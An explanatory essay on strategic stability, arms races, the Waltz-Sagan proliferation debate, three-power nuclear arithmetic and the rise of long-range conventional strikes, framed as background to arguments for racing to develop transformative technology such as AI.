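# Strategic instability and the pressure to develop transformative technology faster

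## What do strategic stability and an arms race mean?

Strategic instability is a condition in which rival states have reason to strike first, or to build up their forces quickly, because each fears what the other could do to it. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons. A government that believes the military balance is unstable may also conclude that it must hurry to develop a transformative technology, one that would change the economy or the balance of power as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. Supporters of an American crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, and since 2024 people have made a similar argument in the dispute over how fast to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the concepts needed to judge the argument date from the Cold War.

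### Stability in a crisis and over the years

Strategic stability exists when rivals deter one another from attacking and none of them would gain by escalating to nuclear use. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines it in nearly these terms. According to Troitskiy (2021), a joint statement by the United States and the Soviet Union in June 1990 similarly equated stability with a lack of incentives to conduct a nuclear strike. Others use the phrase more loosely. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) cites Edward Warner, an American arms control negotiator, who found people using it to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, or even peaceful and harmonious relations. The narrow sense is more useful here because states can be hostile to each other and still have no reason to strike first.

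Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of an advantage in striking first during a crisis. Arms race stability is the absence of an incentive to build up forces because a rival might do so. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of crisis stability in 1960. Suppose that two states are in a confrontation and each has missiles that the other could destroy on the ground. Neither wants war, but each knows that whoever fires first will come off better, and that the other knows this too. Fear of a surprise attack can then lead either state to launch one.

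Acton argues that crisis instability and arms race instability are the same thing on different timescales. A state that fears an attack on its nuclear weapons can use them within minutes. It can put them on alert within hours or days, as China's defence minister, Lin Biao, did in October 1969 because he feared an imminent Soviet strike. Over months it can move weapons it already has. Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike, and this appears to have contributed to the Soviet decision to send missiles to Cuba. Over years the state can build more weapons, or new kinds that are harder to destroy.

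*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes an arms race as a competition for superiority in developing and accumulating weapons. Rivals sometimes compete more out of fear of falling behind than because they need the weapons. Schelling's generation thought that such races could themselves cause war. Gavin, a historian, doubts it. The most intense race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, never came close to war, and many scholars think that arms races mostly reflect existing political quarrels. An arms race is therefore stronger evidence that states feel insecure than that they are about to fight.

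### Second-strike capability

A state has second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. This removes the advantage of striking first. Suppose a state has 100 single-warhead missiles, 80 in underground silos and 20 on submarines that no enemy can find. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Each silo has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both, so about three of the 80 remain. With the 20 at sea, the state has about 23 missiles left, each able to destroy a city.

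The attacker has used 160 warheads and could now lose up to 23 cities, a loss that would outweigh almost any political aim. Doubling the attack to four warheads per silo would hardly help. It would destroy practically all the silos, but the 20 missiles at sea would remain, so the extra 160 warheads would destroy only three more missiles.

The result changes if the attacker can find the submarines. If it destroys nine in ten of the missiles at sea, about five missiles survive in all. If it also has a missile defence that stops four in five of those, one gets through. A leader who expected war anyway might now risk attacking first, and the other side, knowing this, would have a reason to launch before it lost its missiles. An attacker also needs fewer missiles if each carries more warheads. The original attack uses 160 missiles to destroy 77 if each carries one warhead, but only 16 missiles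 if each carries ten. This is why the United States, in its 2010 nuclear policy review, favoured removing the extra warheads from its land-based missiles.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that when both sides have survivable forces, neither can fend off an attack, but neither has reason to launch one. Both can therefore be secure at the same time, and neither has to match every increase on the other side. Deterrence was also cheap, as the United States was then spending less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. Survivable forces are necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient. Acton points out that emotion, bad advice and poor communication also affect a decision to strike first, and these are hard to quantify and so are left out of such calculations.

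### The security dilemma

A state can acquire nuclear submarines for retaliation without making its rival's submarines any less safe. Most weapons are different, which creates what Jervis and others call the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind.

No authority above states can enforce their promises. Even a government that is sure of its neighbour's good intentions today cannot be sure of them in ten years, and it cannot guarantee its own either, as Jervis wrote in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* So it arms as insurance. The neighbour sees the arms but not the motive, and arms in turn. The first government knows that it meant no harm, so it mistakes the neighbour's fear for hostility. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, reasoned this way in 1949 when he assured a Senate committee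 that only a guilty country could think the new NATO treaty was directed against it.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, applies the same logic to a race. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, if only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum therefore recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, which by its own reasoning would have left Britain just as safe and saved the money.

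Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which involves both cost and timing. If fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking forces, each reply in an arms race can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race slows. If the reply costs two dollars, the race escalates. Timing concerns whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces that states already have. Cost mostly affects arms race stability, and timing mostly affects crisis stability.

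The other variable is whether an observer can tell attacking forces from defending ones. Fixed forts can't be used to invade, but tanks can be used both to invade and to stop an invasion. When observers can tell the difference, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor gives warning by buying attacking weapons. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels. Missiles that can only hit cities in retaliation count as defensive, while a shield over one's own cities counts as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

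| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attacking from defending forces** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Nuclear case: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | The dilemma exists, but states can live with it. Nuclear case: both rely on well-protected land-based missiles with single warheads. |
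| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning. Nuclear case: both rely on submarines, and both can hunt them effectively. | Doubly stable. Nuclear case: both rely on submarines that neither can find. |

Jervis thought that most of history belonged in the upper right-hand box. The table assumes that states do worse the more the advantage shifts towards attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) challenges this assumption with a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is still the best case in the model, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. But welfare falls as attack becomes easier and then rises again, so the worst outcome is somewhere in the middle.

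### Does fear or weakness lead to war?

The security dilemma seems to be a reason for restraint, but only if the rival is frightened. Scholars have two accounts of how states end up in wars that at least one of them wanted to avoid, and these have opposite implications for whether to race. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compare them. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other becomes more frightened or angry and more belligerent, the first concludes that it was too mild, and a small dispute becomes a large one. In the deterrence model, the mistake is making concessions. The other state sees them as weakness, demands more, and ignores the warning when its rival is finally prepared to fight.

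The standard examples are the German naval build-up before 1914, which led Britain to build more ships and move closer to France, and the Munich agreement of 1938, which convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight. Someone thinking of the naval build-up will expect a race to provoke the rival, while someone thinking of Munich will expect the rival to exploit any sign of falling behind.

Which view fits depends mainly on what the rival wants. Firmness works better against a state bent on expansion, and conciliation works better against one content with the status quo. *The spiral vs. deterrence model in international relations* (Good Authority, 2024) stresses that governments find it very hard to know which kind they face. According to the lecture notes, some concessions also hand over assets that make the other side stronger, and a stronger state may enlarge its aims because it can take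 more. A lead in a powerful technology would be such an asset, so even if a rival is content today, that is limited reassurance about what it would do with one. This favours the deterrence view, but the rival can reason the same way. Schelling never fully settled the matter. Gavin observes that he urged states to reassure their enemies when he wrote about arms control, and to avoid looking weak when he wrote about deterrence.

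### Two kinds of first strike, and two kinds of balance

Fear can lead a state to attack for two reasons, which call for different remedies. A state strikes pre-emptively because the enemy seems about to attack. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example. A state strikes preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Bismarck called preventive war suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment. Second-strike capability removes most of the motive for pre-emption but less of the motive for prevention, because a state whose forces are safe now may still expect a rival's new weapon to endanger them in five years.

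All of this depends on what leaders believe, and they can be wrong in either direction. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attack had a great advantage and that the next war would be short. In fact, trenches and machine guns had given the advantage to the defence, and Jervis argues that governments which understood this would have had no reason to rush. In the 1950s leaders made the opposite mistake and did not notice that American and Soviet bombers and missiles were vulnerable. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if they had noticed, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. The example of 1914 needs some caution because, according to Gavin, most historians now think that the war resulted from deliberate political choices and that military timetables played a smaller part.

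Beliefs about the nuclear balance can also be self-fulfilling. If both sides think that having more warheads gives an advantage in a confrontation, the side with more will stand firm and the other will give way, even though each could still destroy the other. New technologies widen the gap between the actual balance and the perceived one. Nobody yet knows how they will affect second-strike forces, and Trinkunas and Lin argue that this uncertainty itself makes riskier nuclear postures more tempting to states. The difficulty grows with the number of states involved. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, notes that strategic stability was conceived with two nuclear powers in mind, and there are now nine.

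People who think an unstable balance is a reason to develop a technology faster make three arguments. A rival may develop it first and use its lead against everyone else. Waiting prolongs exposure to a danger that the technology might end. And a long period of uncertainty about who is stronger leads to miscalculation.

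## Does the spread of nuclear weapons to more states make war more likely?

All three arguments assume that the balance is unstable. A common reason for thinking so is that nine states now have nuclear weapons, up from two in 1949, and most people expect each new nuclear state to make war more likely. In 1981 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that each one makes war less likely. His dispute with Scott Sagan, who studies how military organisations behave, still shapes the subject.

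### Waltz: nuclear weapons make states careful

Waltz (1981) argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that wars usually come from miscalculation, and that nuclear weapons make it hard to miscalculate. Leaders with conventional weapons can gamble, because defeat is distant and their losses will probably be limited. In 1853 and 1854 Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia and blundered into the Crimean War. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although they thought their forces evenly matched. A leader facing a nuclear rival does not need a close estimate of the other side's strength, because it hardly matters whether he would lose two cities or ten. To attack, he needs to be nearly certain of success, whereas probable success is enough in a conventional war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the American air force's Tactical Air Command would promise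 to destroy only 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island.

Waltz thought that small, poor states could also deter attack, by deploying perhaps ten real weapons and ten dummies. An attacker would have to know how many were real, where they were, and that nobody would move or fire them before its strike landed. China in the 1970s had obsolete bombers and missiles of doubtful accuracy, but Waltz saw no Soviet aim that was worth the risk of losing Vladivostok and possibly Moscow. He also thought that rulers only had to care about what they might lose, not be wise, for deterrence to work. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya kept his fighting with Egypt in July 1977 within limits.

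The same reasoning led Waltz to expect less arms racing. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made every older battleship obsolete, so rivals had to respond. A missile that only has to reach a city does not become obsolete when a rival builds a better missile. Like Jervis, Waltz concluded that a state with second-strike capability need not match the weapons other states add, so it has no military reason to hurry.

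Waltz attached two conditions. The spread should be slow, because rapid change could be destabilising, and the world should stay bipolar, with two great powers that each have only the other to watch. He believed no third state would soon match the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Sagan: armed forces may not serve the state's interest

Sagan agrees that leaders generally mean to act rationally. In *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article, he objects that military organisations hold the weapons. These organisations have their own interests, follow routines, pursue narrow goals and tend to learn only after something has failed. Sagan argues that they can fail at each of the three requirements of deterrence: nobody must attack while a rival is still building its first weapons, both sides must have second-strike capability, and nobody must fire a weapon by accident or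 without authority.

On the first requirement, Sagan found that senior American officers kept recommending preventive war long after civilians had ruled it out. Truman dismissed the head of the Air War College in September 1950 for advocating it to the press. In November 1954, five years after the first Soviet test, Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. Eisenhower had already asked a group of officers what they would do with such a victory, which would leave starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs argued that a strike on China's nuclear sites was feasible, and in 1969 the Soviet military prepared for one. Political leaders stopped both plans. Sagan fears that many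 new nuclear states will lack civilians strong enough to stop such plans. In September 1965 Pakistan's military-led government attacked India over Kashmir before India could complete an expected military build-up.

States sometimes leave their forces vulnerable, although Waltz assumed that none would tolerate this. Missile submarines became the safest part of the American arsenal, but civilian outsiders had to press for them because the US Navy's leaders feared that missiles would take money from traditional ships and did not want them. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no dependable second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Routine can expose even forces that look safe. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel. Its dawn patrols always ended at 7.30, and the Israelis attacked at 7.45, when the planes had landed to refuel. In the early 1970s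 the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable in the Pacific and put up a sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. The Americans tapped the cable, learned the patrol plans and sent a submarine to trail each Soviet missile submarine in that ocean.

The third requirement nearly failed several times in October 1962. The American Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a California base and then launched the tenth on a scheduled test, although Soviet intelligence might have noticed the warheads and mistaken the launch for an attack. On 28 October, the North American air defence command received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape.

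None of these episodes ended in nuclear war, so Waltz's supporters can also cite them as evidence. But they count against his premise that any leader will foresee the catastrophe and hold back, even when the opponent's arsenal is rudimentary. The restraint in these cases came from particular people, some of whom overruled their professional advisers. However, most of Sagan's evidence about preventive war concerns officers who gave advice, and they might have been more cautious if they had been making the final decision.

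### Counting pairs

One simple argument for Sagan's conclusion uses only the number of nuclear states. Among n states, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs that could fight. Going from nine nuclear states to twelve, a 33 percent increase, therefore raises the number of pairs by 83 percent, from 36 to 66.

Some pairs of nuclear states are much more likely to fight than others, so the danger does not grow in step with the number of pairs. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) examined every pair of states that both had nuclear weapons at some time between 1954 and 2010. It counts 44 pairs, more than today's 36, probably because South Africa had the bomb until about 1990. Of these, 25 have no recorded military conflict, including Britain and France. The paper scores each pair's conflict in each year from 0 to 6. If each pair's average score is multiplied by its years as a nuclear pair, five pairs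 account for about 85 percent of the total: India and Pakistan, the United States and China, the United States and Russia, the United States and Pakistan, and Russia and China. If South Korea built a bomb, it would add nine pairs, but its pairing with North Korea would be far more dangerous than those with Britain or Israel.

The count also understates the danger in other ways. Accidents happen inside a single arsenal, so more arsenals mean more accidents even if no two states have a quarrel. One state's weapons can also lead others to acquire them. Waltz himself lists having a nuclear-armed adversary among the reasons for wanting the bomb, and cites the sequence of China, India and Pakistan. India tested five weapons in May 1998. According to Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Pakistan then claimed six tests, five to match India's and one to answer its 1974 test. *What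 Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (Just Security, 2026) describes a revived debate about nuclear options in Japan and South Korea and the first signs of one in Poland, although none of them has moved towards a weapon. When a state arms because its enemy has, the two form a hostile pair, which is more dangerous than the average pair.

The spread of nuclear weapons also makes it harder to know who launched an attack. If only two states have them, each knows who struck it, but if nine do, a victim among them has eight suspects. Waltz thought this uncertainty would make states cautious. A nuclear Libya would have to watch even its rhetoric, because a country that did not know who had attacked it might blame Libya and strike. But the same uncertainty could then lead to war against a state that had done nothing.

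### Three powers that each want to match the other two

Waltz's second condition, a world with only two great powers, is the one that has changed most. Suppose that powers A, B and C have a, b and c warheads, and that each wants at least as many as the other two combined, in case they act together:

a ≥ b + c

b ≥ a + c

c ≥ a + b

Adding the three lines gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c). A positive number cannot be at least twice itself, so no positive force levels satisfy all three powers.

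Less ambitious aims can conflict too. Suppose the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, Russia wants only to match the United States, and China stays at 600 warheads. If the United States and Russia start at 1,550 each, the United States builds up to 2,150, Russia matches it, and the United States then goes to 2,750. Each round adds 600 warheads to both arsenals.

The result is different if each power wants only a fixed number of warheads, say 100, to survive an attack. A power that keeps 100 on submarines that nobody can find has enough, whether one rival attacks or two, and however much its rivals build. This is Waltz's argument applied to three powers.

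Most forces are partly vulnerable, so the number of warheads a state needs depends on q, the average number of warheads that each attacking warhead destroys. If all three powers have x warheads each and two of them fire everything at the third, the third keeps x − 2qx. To be left with 100, it needs 100/(1 − 2q), compared with 100/(1 − q) against a single rival of equal size.

| Warheads destroyed by each attacking warhead (q) | Force each power needs, two powers | Force each power needs, three powers |
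|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 125 |
| 0.25 | 133 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 200 | No level is enough |

A joint attack in which both rivals use every weapon is unlikely, but cautious planners may prepare for it. If forces are well hidden, adding a third power makes almost no difference to stability. As forces become easier to destroy, three powers lose any stable balance well before two would. At q = 0.5, two powers can both be secure with 200 warheads each, but with three powers, every increase in warheads that protects one takes as much security from the other two.

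This question became practical on 5 February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (RAND, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, more than double its size five years earlier. That figure includes warheads that are not deployed, so it is not directly comparable with the treaty limit. In 2023 a bipartisan American committee concluded that US nuclear forces were insufficient for confronting Russia and China together. China refuses to negotiate limits because its arsenal is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

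Analysts disagreed that month about what would follow. Rodgers and Horschig (2026), in *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, thought a build-up by all three powers almost inevitable, and expected the United States and Russia to deploy more than 1,550 warheads. The RAND commentary described an immediate race like that of the Cold War as unlikely, because Washington and Moscow now seem more confident that their forces would survive a first strike. According to the algebra, the first forecast is right if the powers want to match one another's numbers, and the second is right if they only want enough weapons left after a first strike.

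American policy has elements of both. Waltz conceded that the superpowers had raced because they prepared to fight a nuclear war as well as to deter one. The number of cities worth hitting is small and fixed, but a state that also aims at its rivals' missiles needs more weapons whenever either rival builds more. The RAND commentary predicts that the United States will improve its accuracy against mobile targets and its ability to destroy hardened silos. In the table, this would raise q and move the powers down a row or more without anyone adding a warhead. Missile defence has a similar effect. In 1967 the United States proposed a light defence against China, and Waltz thought that building it might have prompted the Soviet Union to expand its own forces. Eliason and Lynch, in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm*, see the same danger in Golden Dome, the missile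 shield planned by the second Trump administration, which could temporarily put Chinese and Russian second-strike capabilities at risk.

A third major power makes an arms race more likely but not inevitable. A government that judges its safety by whether its arsenal matches those of two rivals combined will nearly always find itself behind, and may conclude that it must hurry, even if its submarines are as safe from attack as before.

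### What the statistics show

Theory alone does not settle the dispute, so researchers have turned to records of past conflicts. They usually compare pairs of states year by year to see whether pairs in which both have nuclear weapons fight less than pairs in which only one or neither does. Many also test the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states feel freer to fight smaller wars when they trust each other not to start a nuclear one.

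Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states. The study estimated that war was about 2.7 million times less likely when both states had nuclear weapons than when neither did, but more likely when only one did. Nuclear pairs also took more risks in minor disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

Bell and Miller (2015) re-analysed the same data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. In an earlier account of the work (2013), they traced the figure to a computational error that exaggerated the effect by a factor of several million. Using the method they considered right, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Nuclear pairs were also no more likely to have minor clashes, after accounting for how much they had fought before getting the bomb. Nuclear states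 have other reasons to avoid fighting each other: a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive, and most of them are far apart. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but were no more likely to go to war. Bell and Miller think this is because nuclear states widen their interests and quarrel with countries they had not fought before.

A result of "not significantly less likely" does not rule out even a large effect, because wars are rare and nuclear pairs are few. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, showed that the finding about one-sided pairs also depends heavily on using every pair of states in the world as the comparison.

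Bailo and Goldsmith explain why comparing all pairs of states can mislead. Their data cover 566,221 pair-years, and 99.5 percent of them contain no military dispute. Botswana and Costa Rica, which nobody would expect to fight with or without nuclear weapons, count as much as India and Pakistan. The average conflict score is 0.25 for pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons, 0.04 for pairs with one nuclear state and 0.01 for pairs with none. The tendency of states with dangerous enemies to build bombs probably explains much of the 25-fold gap between the first group and the last.

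Their own method compares a pair of nuclear states with an artificial version of that pair. They build it by weighting a pool of 17 to 27 other pairs, none with two nuclear states, so that the pool's combined conflict record resembles the real pair's record before both states had nuclear weapons. The artificial pair's later record estimates what would have happened if the second state had not acquired the bomb. They could do this for only three pairs. India and Pakistan had more conflict after 1990 than the artificial pair, China and India had less after 1988, and North Korea and the United States had no substantial increase after 2006.

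A model by the political scientist Robert Powell may explain part of this. A weaker state that cares more about a dispute, as Pakistan does about Kashmir, can start a limited fight and rely on the risk of nuclear war to hold back its stronger opponent. Where neither side cares much, as on the Chinese-Indian border after the 1960s, the same risk restrains both. Under this model, North Korea should have behaved like Pakistan but did not, although there were only a few years of data after its first test.

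The usual measures may leave out indirect conflict. When Atwell and Logan (2026) added it to the data in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, they found significantly more of it between nuclear states. This result fits the paradox better than Bell and Miller's does. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012) conclude in *Conventional Wisdom* that acquiring the bomb is often a violent process. This supports Sagan's concern about the period before a new arsenal is ready, and is a reason to treat the effects of getting weapons separately from the effects of having them.

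*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because states avoid starting a fight that could quickly become nuclear. A nuclear balance can therefore be unstable in the technical sense and still have fewer wars, though any war that did start would be more dangerous.

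All these studies have few cases to work with. The Kargil conflict of 1999, in which India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir, passed 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for a war, and whether a data set counts it can change the result for nuclear pairs. Scholars also disagree about why India did not send its troops across the line that divides Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith quote one specialist who attributes this mainly to concern for world opinion and another who attributes it to Pakistan's bomb, and they see no evidence that could decide between them. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, takes the second view and counts the episode in Waltz's favour.

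There has never been a nuclear war between nuclear states. If the chance of one had been a constant 1 percent a year since 1949, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding it for the 77 years to 2026. At 4 percent a year, that chance would have been about one in 25. The record is therefore consistent with a risk close to zero, as Waltz would expect, but also with one that would be intolerable over a century. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) argues that Waltz has to be right every time, since a single nuclear war would be enough to prove Sagan right.

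### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, the pair with the highest conflict score, fought for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. According to Eliason and Lynch, both sides threatened to use nuclear weapons and reportedly prepared their forces to do so. Eliason and Lynch count four high-intensity conflicts between the two countries since their 1998 nuclear tests.

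Waltz predicted that nuclear states would not fight long or hard, and the fighting stopped quickly without any nuclear use. But he also wrote that minor nuclear states would have even better reasons than major ones to avoid any fighting, which is hard to reconcile with four conflicts in 27 years. He did make an exception for territory that does not clearly belong to the state making the nuclear threat, and Kashmir is disputed. This exception preserves his theory but makes it less reassuring, since many rivals that might want the bomb also have disputed borders.

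Sagan's worst fears did not come true either. Neither side launched a preventive nuclear strike, and no accidental launch is known. But Sagan argues that crises expose weapons to hurried decisions, faulty routines and false alarms, even if most crises don't end in disaster, and in May 2025 two neighboring nuclear states reportedly readied their forces at the same time. The best evidence for or against him would be whether anything went wrong inside those forces. Much of the similar evidence from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 became public only decades later.

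## What changes when many states can strike far away without nuclear weapons?

India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones, and many countries without nuclear weapons now own the same kinds of weapons. Only nine states can launch a nuclear strike, but many more can hit an airfield or a refinery hundreds of kilometres away, and a few of those could hit parts of a rival's nuclear force. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and far more pairs of states could exchange long-range conventional strikes.

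### How far the weapons have spread

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook (2026) reports that manufacturers are producing and exporting many more missiles and armed drones than before. Better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets and explode, more like short-range missiles. According to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime and similar export arrangements cover only parts of the problem.

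European governments have moved quickly on long-range strike. In 2024 France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom began a joint effort called the European Long-range Strike Approach. The UK Government's *UK recognises positive development through European Long Range Strike Approach* contains a June 2026 statement by their ministers that lists eight areas of work. These include three classes of ground-launched weapons, the longest-range of which can reach more than 2,000 kilometres, and cheap one-way weapons that can fly more than 500 kilometres.

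Liang and Satoh (2026), in *Europe Seeks Medium-Range Missile Response*, report that France wants a ballistic missile by about 2030, and that Britain and Germany want a weapon with a range of over 2,000 kilometres within a decade. They also report that the Dutch junior defence minister challenged local firms to produce cruise missile prototypes in six months. Hill (2026), in *Europe’s fresh focus on deep precision strike*, reports that at the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, 12 European allies committed $50 billion to speeding up such projects.

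These governments fear a war with Russia, have seen long-range missiles used in Ukraine, and have begun to doubt that the United States would defend them. They are hurrying because they think the balance has become unsafe, which is the motive this dispute is about.

### When striking first pays

The exchange ratio is the number of enemy launchers an attacker can expect to destroy for each missile it fires. The higher the ratio, the stronger the incentive to fire first. A missile with one warhead and an 80 percent chance of destroying its target has a ratio of 0.8. A missile with three such warheads, each aimed at a different launcher, has a ratio of 2.4.

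Suppose two rivals each have 100 launchers with one missile apiece, and one fires 30 missiles at the other. If each missile carries a single warhead, the attack destroys 24 launchers. The attacker has used more missiles than it destroyed and is now the weaker side, with 70 missiles against 76. If each missile carries three warheads, the attack destroys 72 launchers and leaves the attacker with 70 missiles against 28. When both sides have three-warhead missiles, each therefore has a reason to fire them before they are destroyed. SIPRI names the spread of multiple-warhead missiles as one of the two most destabilising developments in nuclear forces.

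The calculation changes when the attacker's weapons cost much less than what they destroy. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into the country over several months. The attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. That is at most about 0.4 aircraft per drone, which is a poor ratio by the missile standard but an excellent bargain for Ukraine. If a bomber costs a thousand times as much as a drone, an attacker that loses 100 drones for each bomber still destroys ten times the value it loses. A nuclear power could also fire conventional missiles at a rival's nuclear launchers and keep its own nuclear weapons in reserve.

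Spider's Web cost Ukraine far less than the damage it did, but it did not disarm Russia. The temptation to start a nuclear war depends on how much of the other side's nuclear force would survive, and the operation did not hit Russia's missile submarines or land-based missiles. SIPRI estimates that Russia still had about 1,800 deployed warheads seven months later.

Some analysts think conventional weapons will soon threaten much more than bombers. Hoffmann (2024), in *Strategic Stability and the Ukraine War*, argues that they can now credibly threaten missile silos and mobile launchers. A state that feared such an attack would have more reason to fire early in a crisis and to enlarge its arsenal beforehand. Galileo, in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, adds that several conventional hits might disable a silo that would survive one. Galileo accepts that nobody has proved they can disarm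 a major power, but thinks the perception of vulnerability is dangerous by itself, because deterrence depends on leaders' confidence in their forces under the worst assumptions.

The Iran war of 2026 provides some evidence of how well non-nuclear strikes can destroy missile launchers. The National's *Why US military might and Israeli 'magical thinking' have battered* (2026) estimates that 13,000 projectiles hit Iran and that American and Israeli strikes destroyed about 60 percent of its 470 missile launchers, which would leave about 190. The attackers had far stronger air forces and more than five weeks to search, whereas a disarming strike on a nuclear power would have to succeed within hours. Even a very small force might survive such an attack. If each launcher has a 60 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, a state with five has a 92 percent chance of keeping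 at least one.

These are wartime estimates, and a missile defence might stop the few weapons that survived. Even so, the estimates are evidence against the idea that conventional strikes can already disarm a state that hides its launchers well. They are a weaker answer to Galileo's point about perceptions, because a government deciding whether to fire will consider what its enemy might be able to do, and may not trust evidence from another war.

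### Mistaking one kind of attack for another

SIPRI also singles out entanglement, the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces. Trinkunas and Lin give the examples of missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, satellites that warn of both kinds of attack, and communications networks that serve both kinds of force. An attack on the conventional side of such a system may also damage the nuclear side, or look as if it was meant to.

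Galileo illustrates this with a war over Taiwan. The United States might attack the command system of China's missile forces to stop them firing conventional missiles. China's nuclear missiles partly rely on the same networks, so Beijing could mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent. Similarly, Russia's bombers are part of its nuclear force, but they also fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to attack them.

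The target of a dual-capable missile may not know whether a nuclear or conventional warhead is coming. Russia's Oreshnik ballistic missile can carry either. Russia first fired it at Ukraine in November 2024, and Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* records conventional strikes with it as recently as May 2026. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to launch in reply, so a mistake about the warhead could not have started a nuclear exchange between the two, but a nuclear-armed target might launch its own nuclear weapons before it knew which kind of warhead was coming.

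How long a government could wait before responding depends on the weapon. A ballistic missile covers 2,000 kilometres in about a quarter of an hour, while a slow propeller-driven drone needs about eleven hours. Most drones therefore give a government more time to think than missiles do, unless the attacker launches them from close by, as Ukraine did in Operation Spider's Web. Hypersonic missiles have caused particular alarm for leaving so little time, although Trinkunas and Lin note that the new weapons used in Ukraine have not performed as people predicted before the war.

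Under time pressure people rely more on mental shortcuts, and governments may adopt riskier procedures to compensate, such as launching on warning of an attack, before it lands, or giving field commanders advance authority to fire. Trinkunas and Lin recall that during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear tried to enter a military base in Minnesota. The intruder alert spread to other bases, and at an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun. An officer noticed the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off, but he might have missed it if he had had less time.

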